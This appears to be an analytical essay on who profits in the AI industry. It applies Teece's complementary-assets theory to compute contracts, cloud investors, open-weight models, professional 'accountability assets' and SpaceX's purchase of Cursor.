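A supplier that builds a data centre for one customer is in the same position as Canon, which wanted a purchase commitment before helping Apple make a printer. Anthropic's contracts with Google and Amazon give them this protection, because Anthropic must pay the difference if it spends less than the agreed minimum. By early November 2026, Anthropic had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

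Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX will cost about $3.1 billion a month when all the capacity is running, but either company can end them at 90 days' notice after the initial periods. If compute is still scarce in mid-2027, SpaceX can threaten to rent the machines to someone else unless Anthropic pays more, while if compute is plentiful, Anthropic can threaten to leave unless the price falls. This is reasonable for a generic asset because it lets the price follow the market, but it would be dangerous for either side if the machines had been built to suit Anthropic alone.

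The minimum payments move the risk of a slump from the supplier to the developer, and Anthropic has not passed that risk on to its customers. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these customers can leave whenever they like. Many of the largest have no long-term contract, and two of them accounted for nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025, according to *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's commitments for the year from 30 September 2026 come to $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. If revenue fell by 30% from that rate, Anthropic would take in about $47 billion, too little to meet those commitments even before staff costs. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it could survive a year or two of this, though few start-ups could.

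OpenAI publishes much less. It has no stock-market filing, and AIStockWire found no cancellation terms for most of its contracts. In AIStockWire's tally, Oracle accounts for about $300 billion and Microsoft for $250 billion, together three-quarters of OpenAI's total. These figures are only a rough guide, because they include upper limits that OpenAI may never reach and the site's total for Anthropic is well below the company's own. They suggest that OpenAI and Oracle depend on each other, since all of Oracle's total in the tally comes from OpenAI. How the two would fare in a dispute depends on the exit terms, which are private.

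### Suppliers as shareholders and lenders

EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) puts Amazon's investment in Anthropic at $18 billion by the end of June 2026. Amazon has offered a further $15 billion, in steps of $5 billion that depend on compute capacity milestones. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in March and has promised up to $20 billion more, which it can defer if Anthropic misses revenue targets.

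The investors do not get control in return. Amazon's stake is limited to 12% and Google's to 14.99%, although each can waive its own limit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its partners mostly hold non-voting shares.

Amazon's stake in Anthropic, like IBM's 12% of Intel, is too small to give much protection against a price rise, but it protects much better against a threat to cut off supply. Cape Fear Advisors report that Amazon valued its holding at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with it over ten years. If a dispute reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon would lose nearly $24 billion on its investment, which is more than two years of Anthropic's minimum payments.

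The valuation is uncertain because it includes convertible loans, which Amazon carried at $146.2 billion and Anthropic at $130.5 billion on the same day. Even at the lower figure, Amazon's gain as a shareholder is many times the $18 billion it had invested by June. In Teece's account, the owner of a complementary asset profits by charging for it, but Amazon's largest gain from Anthropic has so far come from owning part of the innovator. An ordinary investor who bought at the same time would have gained in proportion, so compute doesn't explain the whole gain, though it probably helped Amazon invest so much on good terms.

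Broadcom has taken on more risk. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes an agreement that lets Anthropic pay the rent on Broadcom's equipment with promises to pay later, up to a total of $42 billion. Interest of 9% a year is added to the debt every quarter, so $1 billion of rent left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors), Broadcom also guarantees $29 billion of the roughly $35 billion owed by a company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic.

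If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose a big customer, hold unpaid notes and owe money to the other company's lenders. Finding new users for the chips would recover only part of the loss. Broadcom therefore depends on Anthropic through finance as well as in the usual way, by tailoring an asset to one user.

### Paying to sell through the clouds

The cloud providers also sell Anthropic's models to their own customers. 龙玥 reports in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, citing the company's prospectus, that 47% of its 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, up from 11% in 2023. Reuters calculated that Amazon and Google kept about $351 million of the $2.16 billion they brought in, or 16%. At the end of 2025 they were also collecting 60% of what customers owed Anthropic, so a dispute over compute could delay its income.

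The commission is small beside the bill for compute, which came to $7.33 billion in 2025 according to Dina. Anthropic's revenue that year was only $4.6 billion, and investors made up the difference. These figures measure how much of the money from AI models passes through the owners of compute, but not their profits, because a cloud company has to buy electricity and chips, and some of what it receives goes to Nvidia.

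### Leasing instead of renting from rivals

Anthropic has responded with a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. Outside partners will find the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, and Anthropic will lease the computing equipment in them. The rent is $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. Anthropic expects this arrangement to supply a growing share of its compute.

Teece assumes in his decision chart that a generic asset is easy to get from someone else, so the chart gives no reason for such a step. But chips are in short supply, and other suppliers may be unavailable or may be competitors that want the machines themselves. Anthropic is still contracting, but for a whole data centre at a time and with partners that do not sell rival models. The danger is that this adds another long commitment. If compute becomes cheap, the firm with the longest lease at the old price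 will be worse off than one that kept renting by the month.

### Open-weight models and imitation

In the bargaining examples, an innovator's share shrank when another firm could copy its technology. The cheapest way to imitate a foundation model is to download an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights so that others can run and adapt it.

This first became possible on a large scale by accident, as Azoulay and colleagues describe. In early 2023 Meta offered its Llama model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had posted the weights online. University groups soon released improved versions, such as Stanford's Alpaca. By the end of that year, 30% of the language models introduced by start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. A leaked internal Google document warned that open models were closing the gap in weeks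 and with very little money.

The leak damaged secrecy much more than it damaged the leading firms. Azoulay and colleagues note that customers kept adopting models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's revenue has since grown from $41 million in 2023 to $17.0 billion in a single quarter, while any of its customers could have downloaded a model for free. Publishing the weights also gives away only the finished model, and Meta would still have controlled the computers it would use to train the next one.

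They thought the best hope for open models was a "rogue" technology giant, probably Meta, that gave its models away to help its other businesses, as Google had done with Android. By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models came from China. Some of their developers are start-ups, such as Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and these are a further exception to the idea that newcomers would be confined to applications.

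The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, and this lag largely determines what a closed model is worth. Suppose a developer spends $4 billion on a model that earns $1 billion a month more than it costs to run, until a free model matches it and the extra profit disappears. The developer gains $2 billion if the lag is six months and loses $1 billion if it is three. It can keep the higher price by releasing a better model before the free one arrives, but it then has to pay for another round of training, so faster imitation makes the leading developers rent chips more often.

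Open-weight models probably have a much larger share of use than of revenue. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own machines pays the developer nothing. Competing hosting services all pay the same for the weights, so competition pushes their prices down to roughly the cost of compute. The developer gives up the profit on the model, and customers receive most of it while chips are plentiful. When chips are scarce, hosts must outbid other users for them, and part of the gain goes to chip owners, who earn their rent whichever model is running.

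## AI applications and the assets their owners control

Unlike open-weight developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for their models. Many of their customers are companies that use a general model to build products for lawyers, accountants, doctors or programmers. When a law firm buys one of these products, the model developer, the product's maker and the owners of anything else the work needs, such as case records, all want a share of the payment.

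### Why a widely useful technology can earn its maker little

In his 2018 article, Teece turns from single products to "enabling technologies", which keep improving and make new products possible in several industries. He names AI as one, and argues that the makers of such technologies typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create.

His example is the British glass company Pilkington, which introduced the float process for making flat glass in 1959. By 1962 the process cost over a third less than the plate-glass process then in general use, and by 1974 about 75% less. Pilkington had strong patents, yet it licensed the process to any company that would pay 6% of its revenues.

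Suppose plate glass costs 100 to make and sells for 100, and float glass costs 25 to make. A licensee that can still charge 100 pays Pilkington 6 and keeps 69. If competition pushes the price down to cost, the licensee charges about 26.6, Pilkington receives 1.6 and the buyers save the rest. Pilkington therefore gets 2% to 8% of the 75 that its process saves.

The earlier bargaining examples suggest that Pilkington could have done better. It held the patents, many firms wanted a licence, and a glassmaker without one would eventually have been left with a process that cost four times as much. Teece's explanation is that no single firm can own the complementary assets for every use of a widely useful technology. Pilkington was a family company that could not build float plants all over the world. Licensees knew this, so Pilkington could not credibly threaten to supply their markets itself.

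Teece adds that the value of an enabling technology may be unclear at first, and that regulation can stop its maker from charging for it. AT&T, which was heavily regulated, patented the transistor but licensed it widely for almost nothing. As a large buyer of telephone equipment, it seems to have expected to gain from competition among its licensees. It missed out on the transistor's value outside telecommunications.

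The maker also usually sells to other firms instead of to final customers, and finds it hard to charge each buyer according to what the technology is worth to them. AI developers have this problem because they mostly charge by the amount of text a model handles. Suppose that for every contract review worth $50 to a customer, a model sorts 100 emails worth $1 each to other customers, and each job needs the same amount of computing. If the developer can set only one price per job, it takes in $50 by charging $50 and $101 by charging $1. It therefore charges $1, and the other $49 of the contract review's value goes to the law firm or to the company that sells it a contract-review product. The developer can avoid this by selling its own contract-review product at a higher price, but it then competes with its customers.

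Model developers have one advantage over Pilkington in that they sell access over the internet and so do not need a factory in each country.

### The advantage of having many markets

*Profiting from enabling technologies?* (Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues, 2021), which Teece co-wrote, extends this account. It points out that a general technology costs more to design than a specialised one and fits each use less well. A laser that can drill metal and treat skin tends to do each job worse than a laser built only for that job. The maker's earnings equal the number of industries it sells to, times the value in each, times the share of that value it keeps, minus the cost of design.

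Suppose a skin laser is worth 100 to its buyers and the maker keeps 30% of that, or 30. A general laser is worth only 60 in each industry and the maker keeps 15%, or 9, but it sells in ten industries and earns 90. If it costs 40 more to design, the maker is left with 50, which is still 20 more than the skin laser earns. With only four industries it would earn 36, which would not cover the extra design cost. A maker that keeps a small share of the value can therefore still make a large profit if the technology sells widely enough.

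Having many markets can also improve the maker's bargaining position. Gambardella and colleagues note that the maker can choose which industries to serve and may be able to have its licensees compete with each other.

The Silicon Valley company Echelon launched a networking technology in 1990 that could link automatic controls in buildings, factories, homes and vehicles. Tens of millions of devices came to use its standards, but Echelon lacked the complementary assets to sell in all those industries, and another company bought it in 2018 for $45 million.

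Gambardella and colleagues tested part of their argument using a survey of inventors that covered 7,290 inventions with patent applications dated from 2003 to 2005. They treated an invention as enabling if the later patents that cited it came from many different fields. Among narrower inventions without complementary assets, owners with somewhat stronger legal protection were 1.9 percentage points more likely to license or sell the patent and 2.1 points less likely to use the invention in their own products. They found no clear effect for enabling inventions. The survey recorded what owners did with their inventions but not what they earned, so the data can't be used to confirm that makers of enabling technologies keep a smaller share.

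A model developer that sells to law, accounting, medicine and software companies could lose any one legal start-up with little effect on its business, while the start-up would have to find another model. Anthropic is not quite this independent because it has two very large customers.

### Sign-off, records and evidence

An AI agent is a model that plans a task and carries it out by using other software. It can do much of the work that customers used to pay a specialist product to organise. Some founders and investors therefore advise specialist companies to "go headless", which means giving up their own user interfaces and letting agents call their software in the background. Hydari and Muzaffar, who write about AI products for the professions, think this advice suits some products but would ruin others.

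They would let agents take over work that is cheap to check, such as pulling figures from invoices. An audit is different, because its conclusion is useful only if someone can defend it afterwards to a regulator or a court. That takes four things, which they class as cospecialised assets:

- professional sign-off, meaning a licensed accountant or lawyer who puts their name to the result
- regulated workflows, such as audit procedures or clinical protocols
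- evidence trails, which document how the work reached its conclusion
- trusted systems of record, the official files that any new result has to match

They reason that AI makes these assets more efficient, and the assets make its output legitimate. They add that general models can now approximate much of what specialist AI products do, so protection against imitation is often weak and the assets matter more. They also expect only specialist firms to invest properly in these assets. An agent's ability to plan is useful in every profession, but a system for storing audit evidence is no use in a hospital.

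In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar call these "accountability assets" but say they "need not be cospecialized in every case". They rate the degree of cospecialization as low for extracting data from documents and high for audit sign-off and clinical advice. Legal work is mixed, because an outside tool can draft a brief for a lawyer to check, but the lawyer remains responsible for what the court receives. These ratings are illustrations of the theory, not measurements.

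### Do the assets need this particular model?

None of the four assets is clearly cospecialised with an AI product under the switching test. A more efficient evidence trail is worth more, but it could keep its value if a different model did the work. The table applies the test to the four assets, a customer's own archive and one asset that is cospecialised.

| Asset | What the AI product loses without it | What the asset loses if another model replaces this one | Category |
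|---|---|---|---|
| One accountant's or lawyer's sign-off | Little, if another licensed person will sign | Little | Generic, but licensing limits supply |
| A firm's regulated workflow | Much, at that firm | The cost of testing the new model | Mostly innovation-side dependence |
| Evidence trail from earlier work | Much, where new work builds on old | Little, since the records remain valid | Innovation-side dependence |
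| System of record | Much, since there is nothing to check results against | Little, since it also works without AI | Innovation-side dependence |
| A customer's own archive | Much of its advantage for that customer | Little | Innovation-side dependence |
| Regulator's approval covering one model only | The right to sell the product | All its value | Cospecialised |

Hydari and Muzaffar come close to the same conclusion in an appendix to *Going Headless?*, where they write that these assets "do not depend on any single orchestrator for their value". They use "orchestrator" for the company whose agent directs the work. By their definition, such assets are not cospecialised with the agent.

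They could reply that the assets depend on AI in general. The trucking problem applies here too, since a hospital that needed an AI model could still choose among several. Even the general claim is doubtful, because auditors kept evidence and signed opinions long before they had language models.

Reclassifying the assets strengthens Hydari and Muzaffar's advice to hold on to them, because the owner of a needed asset does slightly better if the asset has other uses. But the company that built the AI product often doesn't own these assets. The signature belongs to the accountant, and the patient records belong to the hospital or sit in another firm's software. A start-up that sells AI to accountants may have none of the assets in the table, in which case the theory predicts it will do badly.

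The number of owners also matters. A single hospital's records affect sales only to that hospital, but a software company that ran the records of a third of all hospitals could shut an AI product out of a third of the market.

Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, describes how the accounting and consulting firm KPMG bought an AI assistant that SAP sells with its business software and supplied it with 200,000 pages of records from earlier software migrations. Coding errors reportedly fell by half and consultants saved about 90 minutes a day. KPMG's competitors can buy the same assistant but not the archive, and KPMG could presumably use the archive with another assistant. KPMG is therefore in a stronger position than SAP with this product. But if its rivals have useful archives of their own, competition will force KPMG to pass the savings on to clients as lower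 fees.

All these classifications assume that another model would do the job about as well. *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) argues that it usually would, because the best and fifth-best models now differ by fractions of a point on most public tests. The paper's chart of converging scores is only illustrative, and Costa's employer, HCLTech, sells AI integration to large companies. Costa also describes the systems that control data access, security and staff logins as "co-specialized", though a company's login system works with any model.

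Accountability assets can also lose value. Hydari and Muzaffar cite automated investment advice, which regulators accepted within the existing rules for advisers. If regulators accept statistical checks in place of a signature, the signature will be worth less.

### What an agent gains by controlling the interface

An asset's owner can keep the asset and still lose bargaining power, because customers may stop coming to the owner directly. Hydari and Muzaffar describe three ways the company behind an AI agent can exploit this. It can build its own version of a specialist tool, make its agent choose a different tool first, or learn from what users ask for and which answers they accept. Business contracts often forbid training models on customers' data, but the company can still see which tools its agent calls and where they fail.

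Suppose an agent and the owner of some legal records can together earn 100 from a group of law firms. The owner could earn 70 by selling to the firms through its own website, and the agent could earn 20 without the records. The gain from a deal is 10, so under the equal-split rule the owner gets 75 and the agent gets 25. Now suppose the lawyers get used to asking the agent for everything, and the owner could earn only 30 through its website. The gain rises to 50, and the owner gets 55 and the agent 45. The owner's share falls because its outside option is worse, even though the records are as useful as before.

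A second, equally good agent would reverse this, because the two agents would have to bid for the records. Hydari and Muzaffar therefore advise specialist firms to work with several agents and keep their own customers.

An open technical standard can make a supplier easy to connect to without bringing it any business. The Model Context Protocol, for example, specifies how an AI agent connects to outside tools, but not which tool the agent picks.

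So far the companies behind agents have had mixed success in making money from this position. In 2023 OpenAI promoted plugins from outside firms such as Wolfram, which makes mathematical software, but it later withdrew the programme. In 2025 it launched a checkout inside ChatGPT that charged merchants a small fee on each purchase. By May 2026 it was recommending that most developers send buyers to an outside checkout instead, and only selected partners could use the one in ChatGPT. OpenAI could therefore end a supplier's access unilaterally, but controlling the interface did not let it collect a fee on most sales.

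### Coding tools and the sale of Cursor

Coding is the most closely contested market for AI applications. Cursor, a code editor, began by suggesting the next few lines of a program and now runs agents that write much longer pieces of code. It let programmers choose among models from several developers, and many liked this neutrality. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell coding tools, so Cursor bought its most important input, the models, from its competitors.

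A model developer can earn more by competing with an application than by supplying it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a programmer pays Cursor $100 a month, Cursor pays a developer $60 for the use of its model, and running the model costs the developer $30. The developer makes $30 and Cursor has $40 left for its other costs. If the developer sells its own coding tool for $70, it makes $40 on each customer. Cursor would have only $10 left if it matched that price. Switching developers doesn't help Cursor if they all sell rival tools at similar prices.

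One way out of this dependence is to have a model and the machines to run it. According to Deccan Chronicle's *SpaceX Buys AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Billion Amid AI Race* (2026), SpaceX said in April 2026 that it had the right either to buy Cursor or to pay $10 billion to work with it. SpaceX makes the Grok models and has a great deal of computing power. The two companies released a joint model, Grok 4.5, in July, and the sale closed on 14 August. Cursor (2026) said that SpaceX's chips would let it build stronger models that were also cheaper to run.

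SpaceX had models and chips but lacked an established product among programmers, much as EMI had a scanner but no sales network. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, gives the accounting price of Cursor as $42.5 billion in shares, plus $23.4 billion in share awards that depend on employees staying. Cursor had revenue of $608 million in the 48 days to the end of September, or about $4.6 billion a year at that rate, so SpaceX paid roughly nine times annual sales, excluding the awards.

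Cursor's owners and staff captured a great deal of value while relying on other companies' models. It is harder to say what SpaceX was paying for, but the price may partly reflect future profits from the editor and partly the chance to sell Grok through it.

SpaceX's ownership also led OpenAI to withdraw its models from Cursor. Two weeks after the sale, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would stop supplying them on 12 November and would not supply its forthcoming model, Astra, at all. Its contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract after Elon Musk bought it and Musk had admitted that his AI company, xAI, violated OpenAI's terms. Twitter and xAI are now both part of SpaceX.

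xAI's violation was to use OpenAI's models to help train its own, which is a form of imitation. A developer that supplies its model to a competitor takes the same risk EMI took with Toshiba.

Hart (2026) reports in *cursor openai termination ends ide support november 12* that Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, said OpenAI's models handled only 5% of Cursor's AI traffic. Truell had an obvious reason to play down what Cursor stood to lose, and a share of traffic doesn't measure how many customers would leave if they could no longer choose those models. It also doesn't cover Astra, which was not yet available. Still, if the figure is accurate, Cursor depended much more on having several good models than on OpenAI's in particular.

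Cursor had little legal protection. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*, notes that Europe's rules on switching cloud services protect customers who choose to leave a provider, but not those whose provider stops supplying them.

OpenAI let the November deadline pass without cutting off access, SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, and OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX on 2 December. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, the agreement keeps OpenAI's models in the editor, adds Astra and strengthens the protections on how SpaceX may use the models' output. Both companies evidently preferred a deal to parting, but Constantin gives no financial terms, so the outcome doesn't show which had more to lose.

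SpaceX now owns the editor that shows programmers which models they can use. Truell has said that the company is "continuing to double down" on model choice, and the editor still offers rivals' models, along with Grok on every plan. If SpaceX made Grok the default, it would use the same power over selection that Hydari and Muzaffar attribute to the companies behind agents, but against other model developers.

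### Signs that application firms are keeping the profit

Ehsan suggests that investors watch whether SpaceX's AI revenue keeps rising and whether the company keeps access to OpenAI's models. Revenue is a poor guide to profit, because an application firm can double its sales and pass all the extra money to model developers. SpaceX's figures will be especially hard to interpret because Cursor is part of an AI division with third-quarter revenue of $7.6 billion, and SpaceX is in effect paying itself when Cursor uses Grok.

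The margin after paying for models is more useful, especially when model prices fall. Suppose an application firm charges 100 and pays 40 for models, and model prices then halve. If the firm can still charge 100, its margin rises from 60 to 80, and it owns something customers can't easily get elsewhere. If competition forces its price down to 80, its margin stays at 60 and customers get the whole saving.

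During the dispute, programmers could also keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor by opening their own OpenAI accounts and paying OpenAI directly at its standard prices. If many customers do this and still pay for the editor, they value the editor itself and not just access to the models. It would be a similar sign if customers renewed their subscriptions even though a model developer offered a comparable tool for less.

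In law, accounting and medicine, the direction of payment between agent companies and specialist firms would help show which depends on the other. An agent company that pays for access to records needs those records, while a specialist firm that pays to appear first in the agent's list needs the agent's customers. Similarly, if an application firm can replace the model in its product and keep its customers and prices, the model was close to a generic input. If customers follow the old model to another product, the model's developer was in a stronger position to profit from them.
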